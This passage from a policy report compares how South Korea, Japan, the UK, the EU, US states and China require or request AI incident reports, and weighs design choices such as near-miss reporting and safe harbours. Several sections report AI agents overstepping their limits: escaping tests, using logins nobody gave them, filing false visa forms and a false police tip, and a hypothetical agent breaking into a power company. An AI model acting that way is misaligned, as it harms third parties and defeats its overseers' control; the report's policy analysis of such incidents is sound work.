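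Members of the National Assembly are already trying to change the Act. Ahn (2026), in *고위험 AI 관리부터 생성물 표시 완화까지…올 1월 시행 'AI기본법' 개정안 10여건*, counted nine amendment bills between 22 June and 3 August. One would let the state designate and manage models that pose a serious risk to national security or public safety, because its sponsors consider the Act's current safety rules for them inadequate. Another would require companies to set the limits of an AI agent's authority in advance and manage the risks of connecting it to outside systems.

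On 6 November the government's AI strategy committee decided to amend the Basic Act and other existing laws first, and to draft separate legislation only for defence and security, which the Act does not cover (Kim (2026), in *AI 입법, 기존 법률 개정 우선…국가AI전략위 3차 전체회의서 확정*). Ten days later a lawyer at a large Seoul firm complained that it was still unclear which companies owed which duties, and that victims had no adequate procedure for redress when an AI system acting on its own caused an accident (Kim (2026), in *어디까지 고영향 AI인가…AI기본법 적용 현장서 혼선*).

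### Japan: cooperation without penalties

Japan's AI Promotion Act, which became law on 4 June 2025, is mostly about helping the industry grow. The official *Outline of the Act on Promotion*, from Japanese Law Translation, gives Japan's aim as becoming "the friendliest country to develop and utilize AI". The Act has no compute threshold or category of frontier developer, and it does not require companies to report incidents.

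Three articles of Japan's *Act on Promotion of Research and Development* (2025), quoted here from Japanese Law Translation, matter for model developers. Under Article 7, companies that develop or use AI "must cooperate" with the government's measures. Article 16 directs the government to analyse cases in which AI has infringed people's rights, and to give companies guidance and advice based on its findings. Article 25 lets the AI Strategic Headquarters, made up of the prime minister and the cabinet, ask anyone for cooperation when this is "particularly necessary". The headquarters can also ask public bodies for documents and explanations, but the article lists nothing so specific for private companies.

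A company that refuses breaks a legal duty but pays no fine. White & Case's *Japan’s first AI legislation becomes law* mentions the absence of monetary penalties. The official outline lists "announcement" to businesses and citizens alongside guidance and advice, so the government could publicly name a company and describe what it did. That might worry a bank or a carmaker with a reputation to protect in Japan, but it would worry a foreign developer with few Japanese customers much less.

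The best-known case involving these powers arose in January 2026, when users of the social network X were making fake sexual images of real people with its chatbot, Grok. The Cabinet Office asked X to make immediate improvements. On 16 January the minister responsible, Kimi Onoda, said that the company had not responded and that the government would examine every option, including legal measures, according to Reuters' *Japan probing Musk's Grok AI service over inappropriate images* (2026). The Malaysian news agency Bernama reported that the next step might be guidance under the AI law.

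The government had therefore still only warned that it might give advice, even after X ignored its request. There is no sign that it later issued formal guidance or published findings about Grok. Several other governments were investigating X at the same time, and some could fine it, so any later improvement would be little evidence of the Japanese law's effect. The Grok case is also a weak test of how Japan would handle a frontier model, because anyone could see the images on X, whereas officials would depend on the developer to tell them about a dangerous capability or an escaped agent.

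The Act requires the government to review it in light of international trends and make changes if necessary, so Japan could add firmer duties later.

### The United Kingdom: testing by agreement

The United Kingdom has no statute on frontier AI. Its AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body set up in November 2023, tests advanced models, usually before release. *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) points out that AISI has no legal power to make a company share a model.

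For most of its existence, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) hasn't needed a legal power to obtain models for testing. The AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, told Parliament in July 2026 that AISI was already receiving recent frontier models before release from developers including Google DeepMind, according to eWeek's *UK Weighs Statutory AI Pre-Deployment Testing Amid Agent Security Incidents*. Whittaker's *Government–industry collaboration to improve frontier AI model security* describes work in 2025 in which OpenAI and Anthropic gave AISI "deep system access". Such access can go well beyond what a customer gets, and can include versions of a model without its usual safeguards and details of how the filters around it work. Testers can then tell whether a refusal comes from the model or from a filter.

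In return, AISI tells developers about the weaknesses it finds so that they can fix them before criminals discover them. Cavanaugh and Camilleri credit the institute with identifying dozens of vulnerabilities in this way. Its testing software, Inspect, is free to use, and institutes in several other countries have adopted it.

The AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* summarised two years of test results for the public. In May 2026 the institute reported that the length of cyber tasks models could reliably complete had doubled every five months since late 2024, and that most of the newest models were ahead of that trend. On 15 April ministers warned business leaders about AI-enabled attacks in an open letter that drew on the institute's test of Anthropic's Mythos (Kendall and Jarvis (2026), in *AI cyber threats*). European Commission officials were not due to fly to San Francisco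 to ask for access to Mythos until six weeks later.

AISI has also had an incident. In his September statement to Parliament, *Artificial intelligence update*, Narayan (2026) listed it among the summer's cases of agents acting beyond their operators' intentions. AISI had deliberately given its agents internet access. It stopped the relevant work, investigated and published the results. Narayan said that existing security practices and thorough monitoring would "almost certainly" have prevented all the reported incidents. He did not announce a duty on developers to report future incidents.

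### Seventeen days without new models

The arrangement failed in September 2026 because the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to share new models with AISI until American agencies had tested them. Stan (2026), in *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*, reports that an official explained the request to Politico by saying, "Because they're American companies". The official said the aim was to secure American systems before sharing the models with partners.

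Anthropic had already withheld Mythos 5.1, which it said was available only to certain American organisations. On 22 September it released Claude Opus 5.5, and OpenAI released GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. Kelly (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, reported that AISI would not get to test the new releases either, the second time in a month that Anthropic had not submitted a model.

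The British government had no legal power to fine the companies, delay the British release of the new models or demand the test results that the companies already had. On 11 October, 17 days after Politico's story, the Telegraph reported that Washington had reversed its position. The change allowed developers to share models with AISI again (The Straits Times, *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models*, 2026), but did not require them to.

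The interruption lasted only seventeen days, but three notable models came out just before or during it. AISI could still test them later as a customer, once the public was already using them, but it had lost its best opportunity to get any flaws fixed before release.

### The argument over a British AI bill

Labour won the 2024 election promising binding rules for the few companies that build the most powerful models, but the government has not introduced a bill. In the autumn of 2026, two parliamentary committees pressed it to act.

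The first was the Joint Committee on Human Rights, which has members from both Houses. Its report of 14 September, *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026), called for a dedicated AI bill and a new regulator. The committee found that developers have too much freedom to pass legal liability on to the firms that use their systems, even though those firms are often less able to prevent harm. It wants to ban the most dangerous uses and regulate others according to risk. Its 20 recommendations include due diligence duties for developers, according to *UK government faces 2-month deadline to answer MPs and peers* (Rijo, 2026). But the report is mainly about discrimination, privacy and redress, so a bill that followed it closely might do little about an agent that escapes from a test.

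The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026) deals with that problem more directly. Published on 18 November, it identifies ten gaps in British protection, including the lack of statutory access to models, compulsory incident reporting, whistleblower protection and a power to stop a release. The committee praises AISI's work but says that voluntary cooperation doesn't guarantee access, disclosure of incidents, or action when AISI and a company disagree about whether a model is safe. The last problem would remain even if every developer shared every model on time, because AISI can only advise.

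In October, *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety* (Breese, 2026) described the government as struggling to agree on how far the rules should go and which risks they should address. The government has moved faster on cybersecurity. Narayan's statement committed £115 million to two programmes, one to build a capability for responding to incidents with AI agents. The Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which Parliament has yet to pass, would require essential services, data centres and managed IT providers to report serious attacks within 24 hours. If a developer's agents attacked a British water company, the water company would have to report it. The bill is not aimed at developers, even though the developer might be the only one who knew where the attack came from.

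### The Manchester Compact

Prime Minister Andy Burnham has put international agreement first. On 30 November he told a parliamentary committee that AI might be approaching a point where it could improve itself without human direction. The same day, AISI warned that current safety methods have "significant limitations" and that there is no reliable proof they will work on more powerful systems, according to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026).

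Burnham wants the G20, the group of large economies that Britain will chair in 2027, to agree a "Manchester Compact". *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026) sets out its four principles. People should be able to tell when AI is going wrong and step in. Independent experts should be able to check how developers manage risks. The public should have confidence that AI is a force for good. Developers should be open about what they know and "quick to report incidents".

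The proposal doesn't yet define an incident, set a deadline or say who would receive a report. AISI is due to publish details of new international standards before the G20 meets in Miami. Those details will matter, because California's law also requires developers to report incidents promptly but did not cover the attack on Hugging Face.

Burnham did not announce a British AI bill alongside the compact. There is a sensible argument for starting with an international agreement, because most leading developers are American or Chinese and a common standard would spare them a different form for each country. But G20 agreements are normally political commitments, so each government would still have to pass a law to bind its companies. Britain could also argue more strongly for compulsory incident reporting if its own law already required it. In the meantime, Burnham has asked companies to be transparent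 and offered AISI's help with independent evaluations, which is the existing voluntary arrangement.

### Goodwill and compulsion

| | South Korea | Japan | United Kingdom |
|---|---|---|---|
| What frontier developers must send unprompted | Results of safety measures, if all three conditions apply | Nothing | Nothing |
| What officials can require | Documents, inspections and corrections | Cooperation, with no penalty for refusal | Nothing under AI law |
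| Maximum fine | 30 million won (about $20,000) | None | None |
| Record by early December 2026 | Investigations and fines suspended | Request to X over Grok | Regular tests before release, with an interruption in September and October |

The United Kingdom has the weakest law but has so far learned the most about frontier models. Supporters of voluntary access attribute this to the speed and depth of that access and to the trust between AISI and the companies.

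AISI had tested Mythos long before the EU's cybersecurity agency got access to a later version, but the EU was also relying on a voluntary request for most of that time. The comparison suggests that an experienced tester with good contacts gets access sooner than a newcomer. It can't show that voluntary requests are faster than orders, because the EU has not yet publicly used its power to order a test.

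The claim about depth is better founded. An official with a court order can make a company hand over a model, but may struggle to make its engineers explain which safeguard worries them. A reluctant company could supply only what the law lists, as late as the law allows. AISI gets fuller help because its findings are useful to the people who help it.

The Tony Blair Institute's *Getting the UK's Legislative Strategy for AI Right* opposes turning AISI into a regulator, on the grounds that this would threaten trust in it as an independent technical body. Engineers may well be less frank with someone who can fine their employer. But depending on developers' goodwill can also make an evaluator less frank. METR's staff admitted that the hope of future invitations had influenced how they worded their report on OpenAI, and AISI has the same reason to be tactful.

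South Korea and Japan offer less support for compulsion than its advocates might hope. South Korea's duties are binding, but the ministry has so far chosen not to enforce them. Japan imposes a legal duty to cooperate but has no means of enforcing it, so X could leave the government's request unanswered. In both countries the problem is weak enforcement, which a legislature could correct with larger fines and a firm starting date.

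Britain could require developers above a threshold to give AISI access to their models before release, without giving AISI any power to punish them. AISI would go on testing models, and a separate regulator would deal with developers that refused access. The Tony Blair Institute supports a narrow bill on frontier safety that leaves the technical details to expert bodies.

Such a law might have helped in September, when the White House made a non-binding request. A company with a legal duty to the British government would have had a good reason to decline or at least ask for an exception. A British law would probably not have overcome a binding export ban like the one Washington imposed in June.

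## The design choices compared

A government that wants incident reports from AI developers has to decide which companies must report, which incidents they must report, and how soon. The table compares the rules in force or proposed in early December 2026, including two bills, each in its own row.

| Regime | Companies covered | Trigger for a report | Deadline | Recipient | Officials' access | Maximum fine |
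|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act and Code of Practice | Providers of models with systemic risk | Serious incident | "Without undue delay"; 2 to 15 days for signatories | AI Office | Documents, the model, source code | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| California, SB 53 | Developers above 10^26 operations | Critical safety incident | 15 days; 24 hours if life is in imminent danger | Cal OES; for the 24-hour notice, an authority such as the police | None under this law | $1 million per violation, large developers only |
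| New York and Illinois, from January 2027 | As in California | As in California | 72 hours | State authorities | New York: disclosure statements; Illinois: private audits from 2028 | $1 million, then $3 million |
| US federal guidance | Developers that choose to follow it | Control incident or near miss | None that binds | NIST, NSA and CISA | Voluntary | None |
| FRONTIER Act (bill, July text) | Developers above 10^26 operations | Critical safety incident, including stolen weights | 72 hours; 24 hours if life is in imminent danger | Under Secretary of Commerce; for the 24-hour notice, law enforcement | Reports from private verifiers on the largest developers | $1 million per violation per day |
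| China, generative AI measures | Services open to the public | Illegal content or use | Promptly | The authorities | Explanations of data and algorithms, technical help | Set by other laws |
| China, cyber incident measures | Network operators | Serious harm to a network or data | 4 hours for most; 1 hour for critical infrastructure | The authorities | Full analysis within 30 days of dealing with the incident | Set by other laws |
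| South Korea | Developers that meet three conditions | No separate incident report | – | Science ministry, for safety results only | Documents and inspections | 30 million won (about $20,000), suspended |
| Japan | All AI companies | None | – | – | Requests for cooperation | None |
| United Kingdom | None | None | – | – | Voluntary tests by AISI | None |
| Canada, Bill C-34 | Chatbots that simulate a relationship | No incident report; guidelines on calling the police to follow | – | – | Published safety plans | C$10 million or 3% of worldwide revenue, whichever is greater |

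### A theft and a death

Suppose a developer discovers on Wednesday 10 March 2027 that intruders have copied the weights of its newest model. The developer trained the model with 3 × 10^26 operations, sells it worldwide and has signed the EU's Code of Practice. Nobody has used the stolen copy yet.

Suppose also that a woman dies by suicide after months of conversations with the same company's chatbot. On 12 April her family sends the company the transcripts, and its staff conclude that the chatbot probably contributed to her death. Each result below applies if the laws stay as they are and she lived in the jurisdiction named.

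| Law | Stolen weights | Suicide |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act and Code | AI Office by 15 March | AI Office by 22 April |
| State laws on frontier developers | No report | No report |
| California's and New York's laws on companion chatbots | Not relevant | No report of the death |
| FRONTIER Act, if Congress had passed it | Under Secretary by 13 March | No report |
| Securities rule, if the company is listed | Investors by 16 March, if it decides on 10 March that the theft is material | No report |
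| Chinese rules, if the service and its servers are in China | The authorities within four hours | Probably a prompt report, if the chatbot encouraged the suicide |
| South Korea, Japan, United Kingdom, Canada | No report under AI law | No report under AI law |

California requires developers to report the theft of a model's weights only if it results in death or bodily injury, as Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025) explains, and by then nobody could recover the stolen copy.

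The EU deadline of 15 March comes from the Code, and it is less certain that the Act itself covers the theft. LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* argues that courts should go beyond the literal wording of the Act's definition. It reasons that legislators wrote the definition for finished AI systems, while the duty on model providers is meant to inform governments of what the companies know about systemic risk. The Court of Justice does read laws in the light of their purpose, so this argument could well succeed. Until it does, a company that did not report the theft could argue that the definition, as written, does not cover it.

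Older American rules would cover part of the theft. According to *Do AI companies have to disclose dangerous incidents?* (Merken and Scarcella, 2026), a listed company would have to describe the incident's nature, scope, timing and likely financial effect. That would help investors, but it wouldn't tell security officials what the thieves could do with the model. All 50 states also have laws on leaks of personal data. Model weights don't normally count as personal data, so those laws would apply only if the intruders had also taken customer records.

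If the chatbot had referred the woman to a hotline in January 2027, the company would include that referral in the total it sends to California's Office of Suicide Prevention in 2028, but her death would not appear in that report. In the EU, the ten-day reporting period might never begin if another company ran the chatbot and didn't pass on the family's complaint.

Shorter deadlines would change little here. Even if New York cut its reporting deadline from 72 hours to one, it would still receive no report of either event, because neither meets its definition of a reportable incident.

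### Evidence from nine other industries

Wei and Heim reviewed incident reporting in nine American industries: nuclear power, aviation, pesticides, pharmaceuticals, cybersecurity, dams, rail, workplace safety and healthcare. They describe each reporting system along seven dimensions:

- its goal, which is learning or accountability;
- who sends and receives the reports;
- whether it covers safety, security or rights;
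- how close to harm an event must come;
- whether reporting is compulsory;
- whether the reporter can stay anonymous;
- what the recipient does next.

Some of the most complete reporting they found covers aircraft collisions with birds and other animals. One study estimated that the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) learns of 91% of those involving commercial aircraft. Most reports came through one central system, but at least ten others contributed. Air traffic employees supplied 7% of the reports in the database and added details to another 7% that other sources had also reported. AI laws rely much more heavily on a single reporter, the developer, although outsiders were the first to notice several of the 2026 incidents.

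The review also shows how companies can respond to a vague rule. American car makers had to give the road safety regulator documents about safety defects, but the requirement didn't make clear which documents. Manufacturers denied that defects existed, gave confusing answers and insisted that the problems were unrelated to safety. One manufacturer later recalled vehicles for the same problems the regulator had identified.

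Some state data-breach laws had a similar weakness. They exempted encrypted data, and companies failed to report thefts even when the thief had also taken the key. States that closed this loophole saw 13.1% fewer consumer complaints about data breaches. SB 53's test of a "materially" higher catastrophic risk leaves a developer similar room to decide that an awkward event needn't be reported.

Aviation is an imperfect comparison for AI because its incidents are easier to recognize and investigate. A bird strike tends to leave a dent or some feathers, and everyone agrees on what happened, whereas an AI agent that submits a false form leaves an ordinary-looking entry on somebody else's website. Plane crash investigators also have settled methods, while AI researchers have yet to agree on how to classify or investigate an incident.

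The industries also differ in structure. Wei and Heim expect competition to make AI developers reluctant to share technical details that others would need in order to learn. Some of the FAA's voluntary programmes depend on labour unions, which barely exist in AI, and on close cooperation with airlines. If an AI regulator worked as closely with a few rich companies, it could end up serving them instead of the public.

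Anonymity is also harder to protect in AI than in aviation. A pilot's report can be hard to pick out among thousands of others, but the Institute for Security and Technology (2026), a think tank, counts only about five frontier AI laboratories. An engineer at one of them could probably guess which laboratory's incident an anonymous report described.

Wei and Heim didn't weigh the costs of AI incident reporting against its benefits, and they accept that other policies might serve the same goals better. Their review is most useful for showing how particular designs succeed or fail once a government has decided to collect reports.

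### Actual harm or near misses

A law that requires reports only after harm occurs does not cover earlier warning signs, but it produces few reports and has a clear trigger, because a death is easier to recognise than a near miss.

The federal guidance of October goes furthest in the other direction. Hoefer (2026) explains in *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* that a control incident counts even if it affects nobody outside the company. A near miss is an event that stopped short of a control incident but created a "reasonably foreseeable or imminent risk" of one. The guidance excludes cases in which an attacker directed the agent, for example by hiding instructions on a web page. It would also exclude the case of the stolen weights, since the model there is the target of the incident rather than its cause.

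Lawyers could argue at length about what was reasonably foreseeable. A legislature could avoid some of these arguments by listing events that engineers can observe, such as an agent reaching the internet from a closed test, using a password nobody gave it or altering its own logs. The company would then report the event whether or not it thought harm was likely.

Hoefer reports that one of Anthropic's models submitted 20 incomplete visa applications on a live government site in May and August, and that the State Department processed none of them. A rule based on harm would not have required a report, but a rule based on observable events would have covered the first application in May. If Anthropic had noticed and reported it then, the company might have prevented the ones in August.

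### Released models or internal use as well

The findings in the California Legislature's *California SB 53* (2025) describe incident reporting as a way to monitor AI's "post-deployment impacts", but the law's duties also cover models in internal use. In the EU, it is still unclear whether incidents during research count as reportable.

It is reasonable to exempt behaviour in tests from reporting, but only if the test was meant to provoke the behaviour and the behaviour stayed inside the test. Testers try to make a model misbehave, and a laboratory that had to report every time they succeeded might test less. That reason doesn't extend to behaviour the test can't explain. For example, testers might ask a model to escape from a simulated computer, and the model might do so and then use an employee's login to read company email. The escape is what they were testing for, but officials have as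 much reason to hear about the email access as if a customer's agent had done it.

Incident reports would still reveal little about ordinary internal use. *Policy proposal would require firms to disclose how they use AI* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reports that in October the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation proposed that companies disclose how they use AI to develop new models. Such disclosure would be closer to capability reporting. An official who knew that a model was already writing its successor's training code would better understand what an escape from that company's systems could affect.

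### A fast notice or a full analysis

A law can get both speed and detail by requiring more than one report. Wei and Heim suggest phased reporting for severe incidents, with the company giving early notice and adding the results of its investigation later. The EU's Code and China's cyber rules both work this way. SB 53 doesn't require a follow-up, so California gets neither a very fast notice nor a full analysis.

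The right length for the first deadline depends on what the recipient can do with the report. Four hours is enough time to warn other companies that thieves are using a certain flaw, but rarely enough to find out how they got in. Five days lets the company write a better first report, but the same thieves could attack several of its rivals in the meantime.

An organisation harmed by an AI agent may need to know about the incident sooner than any official does, but the AI Act and SB 53 set no deadline for telling it. According to Hoefer, Anthropic detected the false tip to the Philadelphia police in late September and told the department in early October. Detectives could have spent those days following an invented lead. State laws already require companies to tell people when their personal data leaks, and legislators could require similar notice for victims of AI agents.

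### A regulator or a separate body for learning

The usual model for a learning system is the Aviation Safety Reporting System. The FAA regulates airlines, so it gave the job of running the system to NASA, which doesn't. NASA removes identifying details, and with certain exceptions the FAA can't use the reports to punish anyone. The system has received more than 2 million reports since 1975, some of them about hazards that no other source had revealed.

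The American rail regulator copied the design and again put NASA in charge. Only 23 of 800 railway companies joined, and some of those withdrew because they thought the programme ineffective. Protection from punishment was evidently not enough to make most companies take part. The FAA had involved the aviation industry early in designing its programme, which may explain some of the difference.

Neither the EU nor California separates learning from punishment as clearly. In the United States, NIST comes closest to NASA's role because it writes technical standards and doesn't punish AI developers. The October guidance invites companies to tell NIST, the NSA and CISA about incidents and near misses.

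A company may still doubt that what it tells NIST will stay within the agency. That same month, the White House task force warned developers that "a failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated" (quoted in Stan, 2026, *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*).

Regulators may avoid asking for reports that would make their supervision look poor, according to research that Wei and Heim cite. A separate body has less reason to avoid such reports, but it can't order anyone to fix a dangerous system. Reports of serious harm therefore have to reach a regulator, wherever reports of near misses go.

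### Confidential or public reports

Companies rarely publish much about incidents voluntarily. A Stanford group that tracks transparency found that only three of the 13 AI companies it studied regularly reported incidents, according to CalMatters (2025). Publishing incident reports lets customers and researchers compare companies, and it puts pressure on officials who have received a report but not acted on it.

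Information can also stay secret after the reason for secrecy has passed. Wei and Heim note that manufacturers have used court orders and confidential settlements to keep product defects from the public. The bill the California Legislature passed requires Cal OES to leave out of its annual report anything that would compromise a developer's trade secrets or cybersecurity, public safety or national security. With so few developers to report on, a cautious official could use those exceptions to remove most of what readers want to know.

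Developers also share some information privately. The Future of Life Institute (2025) describes an agreement through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, whose parties include Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. It covers exploitable flaws, unauthorised access to models and capabilities that could cause large-scale harm. It is unclear how much the companies use the agreement, but even frequent use would not help a hospital that runs the same vulnerable software.

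The reasons for secrecy weaken over time. A report on stolen model weights could help other thieves while the security hole is open, but much less once the company has closed it. A law could require publication at that point, with trade secrets removed, so lawmakers don't have to choose between a fully public and a fully confidential system.

### The company's own inquiry or outside investigators

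The National Transportation Safety Board investigates American plane crashes. It has no regulatory authority, is insulated from politics, and lets the companies involved and outside experts take part. Wei and Heim report that this makes companies more willing to participate, partly because they gain access to information about the accident.

AI has no public investigator with a legal right of entry. METR could examine the Hugging Face breach only by invitation and on OpenAI's terms, whereas such an investigator could also have looked into the managers' decisions.

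OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and SpaceX have instead agreed to hire private external safety auditors by 31 December and have set January dates for control standards and board reviews, according to *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026). The promise follows an accord that companies signed with the White House. An auditor who already knows a company's systems could start work within hours of an incident. But the company pays the auditor, and people might ask after an incident why the auditor missed the problem.

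The Institute for Security and Technology similarly argues that, with about five frontier laboratories, a government team could assess safety faster and more independently than a new private market. The argument is even stronger for investigations, which are likely to be far fewer than routine assessments. One small team could handle the serious ones and gain experience across companies, though it would have to recruit from the same few specialists as everyone else.

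### GovAI's seven recommendations

GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a policy brief that Zaheed Kara wrote in September 2026, takes a position on most of these choices. GovAI is a research organisation that studies AI policy. The brief recommends that governments:

1. extend compulsory reporting to near misses;
2. include incidents during training, evaluation and internal use;
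3. require independent investigations of sufficiently serious incidents and near misses;
4. require more reliable ways to tell whose agent did something;
5. specify which data developers must preserve;
6. pilot safe harbours for candid, early reports;
7. make developers plan how to fix failures, check that they do so, and share the lessons across the industry.

According to the brief, the public learned of the recent incidents from researchers, evaluators, breached companies and the developers' own announcements, even though several jurisdictions already had reporting laws. That is strong evidence of a gap. Each proposal has drawbacks, mainly too many reports, self-incrimination and leaks.

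The first two recommendations could produce more reports than officials can handle. Suppose a developer runs 50,000 agents a week in tests, and one in 500 tries something it shouldn't. If every attempt were reportable, this company alone would send 100 reports a week. If only one attempt in 20 gets past a safeguard, a rule limited to those would produce five reports a week, and the company could send a quarterly count of the rest. An unnecessary report of this kind wastes an official's time but, unlike a mistaken call to the police about a user, puts no innocent person at risk. Governments can therefore start with a fairly low threshold and raise it once they see what arrives.

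Self-incrimination is a harder problem. A candid report may set out what failed, when the company found out and what its engineers knew. Hoefer observes that this could be just as valuable to a plaintiff, regulator or prosecutor. American companies can't invoke the constitutional right against self-incrimination to avoid reporting, because it protects only individuals. In the EU, the Court of Justice ruled in *Orkem* (1989), a competition case, that the Commission may demand facts and documents but may not force a company to admit an infringement. AI providers would probably claim the same protection.

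Companies are more likely to respond by writing less down, according to research that Wei and Heim cite. GovAI's fifth recommendation would limit this by specifying in advance which records a developer must keep, such as logs of an agent's actions, but it can't make engineers put their worries in emails.

### What a safe harbour would protect

Suppose an AI agent wipes a clinic's records, and within a day its developer reports the damage and admits that an engineer ignored an alert. A narrow safe harbour would stop the regulator from using that admission to justify a fine. The regulator could still base a fine on the alert if it found it in the company's logs, and the clinic could still sue. A broader safe harbour would rule out a fine altogether. The broadest would also block the clinic's lawsuit, so the clinic would have to bear its own losses.

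*Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development*, an earlier proposal, recommends safe harbours against legal liability that arises from taking part in a reporting scheme. It also suggests something like a bond, which developers would pay in advance and get back in stages as long as they took part in good faith. A bond rewards honesty without reducing anyone's right to compensation, though it would have to be very large to influence the richest developers.

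The Institute for Security and Technology opposes a blanket safe harbour because liability for severe harm backs up a developer's other duties. This is a good objection to the broadest version, but it is weaker against the narrow one, which leaves liability for the harm itself in place.

On 12 November, officials from the White House's AI task force recommended that federal agencies ease their liability policies to encourage disclosure (Eastland, 2026, *White House Urges Easing Liability to Encourage AI Disclosure*). The recommendation doesn't bind California's attorney general or a victim's lawyer, so a careful company would still hesitate to disclose.

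The task force also discussed how to get banks, energy companies and emergency services to report AI-powered attacks. EconoTimes' *AI Task Force Weighs Reporting* (2026), relaying a Reuters story, notes that the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 was close to expiring. That law shields companies from some lawsuits when they share information about cyber threats. If it lapses, companies will lose that protection while the government is trying to offer them a new safe harbour.

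GovAI asks only for pilots, which suits the mixed evidence. Physicians said in a survey that legal protection would make them report more, but railways did not join reporting schemes that offered similar protection. A pilot could show whether developers report earlier and include details their lawyers would otherwise not have allowed.

### Leaks and unidentified agents

GovAI's proposals would also create files that attackers want. Preserved logs may contain customers' conversations and the exact steps an agent took to break into a network. A government that collected such logs from every frontier developer would be a very attractive target. It could reduce the risk by leaving the logs with the company, requiring it not to alter or delete them, and letting investigators examine them there.

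Sharing lessons across the industry needs similar care. Other developers need to know that a type of sandbox has a flaw, but they can check their own sandboxes without reading the full record of how an agent exploited it. As the brief says, the EU doesn't require developers to share lessons routinely. This gap could be among the easiest to close.

Better attribution would help victims find out whom to contact. A developer could, for example, make its agents attach an identifying code to the requests they send to websites. This works for companies that want to cooperate, but a criminal who runs an open model on a private computer can remove the code, and there may be no developer able to report what happens next.

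Matias and Zhang (2026), in *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models*, consider this more worrying than the Hugging Face breach. They cite University of Toronto researchers, who showed in June that publicly available models running locally could power a computer worm that changes its strategy as it spreads. Such a model could fall below every compute threshold in the table. Matias and Zhang want independent incident reporting for open models and agents. Such reporting would have to draw on victims, security firms and researchers. The FAA's ten extra channels for reporting wildlife strikes are a closer precedent for this than any of the AI laws.

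### Sharing reports across borders

An AI agent running in California can damage a website in Germany or a government portal in Australia within minutes. Ziosi and colleagues expect many governments to want reports when a model causes serious harm within their borders. Without coordination, a developer might have to fill in a different form for each government during an emergency. Reporting requirements can multiply even within one country. In American cybersecurity, Wei and Heim count at least 45 federal reporting requirements from 22 agencies, some of them duplicates.

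The OECD's *Towards a Common Reporting Framework for AI Incidents* (2025) sets out a common form with 29 items of information about an incident. Seven are mandatory for anyone who uses the framework, but companies and governments don't have to use it. A common form also doesn't settle which events should be reported. The OECD uses "incident" only for events that led to harm and "hazard" for those that could plausibly have done so, so a near miss in Wei and Heim's sense would be classed as a hazard. The OECD's public monitor of AI incidents, launched in 2023, collects news stories and therefore misses whatever companies don't disclose.

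The G7's reporting process is meant to show companies' procedures rather than report individual incidents. Since 2025, companies have been able to answer a questionnaire, run by the OECD, about how they follow the G7's voluntary code of conduct for advanced AI, including how they manage incidents. The OECD publishes the answers. A reader can learn that a company has a plan for responding to the theft of model weights, but not that a theft has recently occurred.

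The model used in nuclear power is more demanding. The International Atomic Energy Agency generally requires a country to have its own national reporting system before it can join the international one. National bodies filter the reports and pass on those with lessons for other countries. If AI had the same rule, the EU could take part with a compulsory system. The United States could offer only its voluntary federal channel and California's law until the New York and Illinois laws take effect.

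The most urgent exchanges of information may be between rival governments. After a summit in September 2026, the United States announced a dialogue on AI with China and a channel for AI incidents, according to Axios' *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*. Neither government is likely to share details of its companies' security flaws with the other, so the channel seems better suited to preventing misunderstandings than to learning from incidents.

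Suppose an American developer's AI agent escapes from a test and breaks into a Chinese power company. Chinese officials might mistake this for an attack by the US government, and a quick message from US officials could correct them. China's rules would give the power company one hour to report a serious breach, but the American developer would have no general federal duty to report. Chinese officials could therefore be deciding how to respond before anyone in the US government knew whose agent it was.
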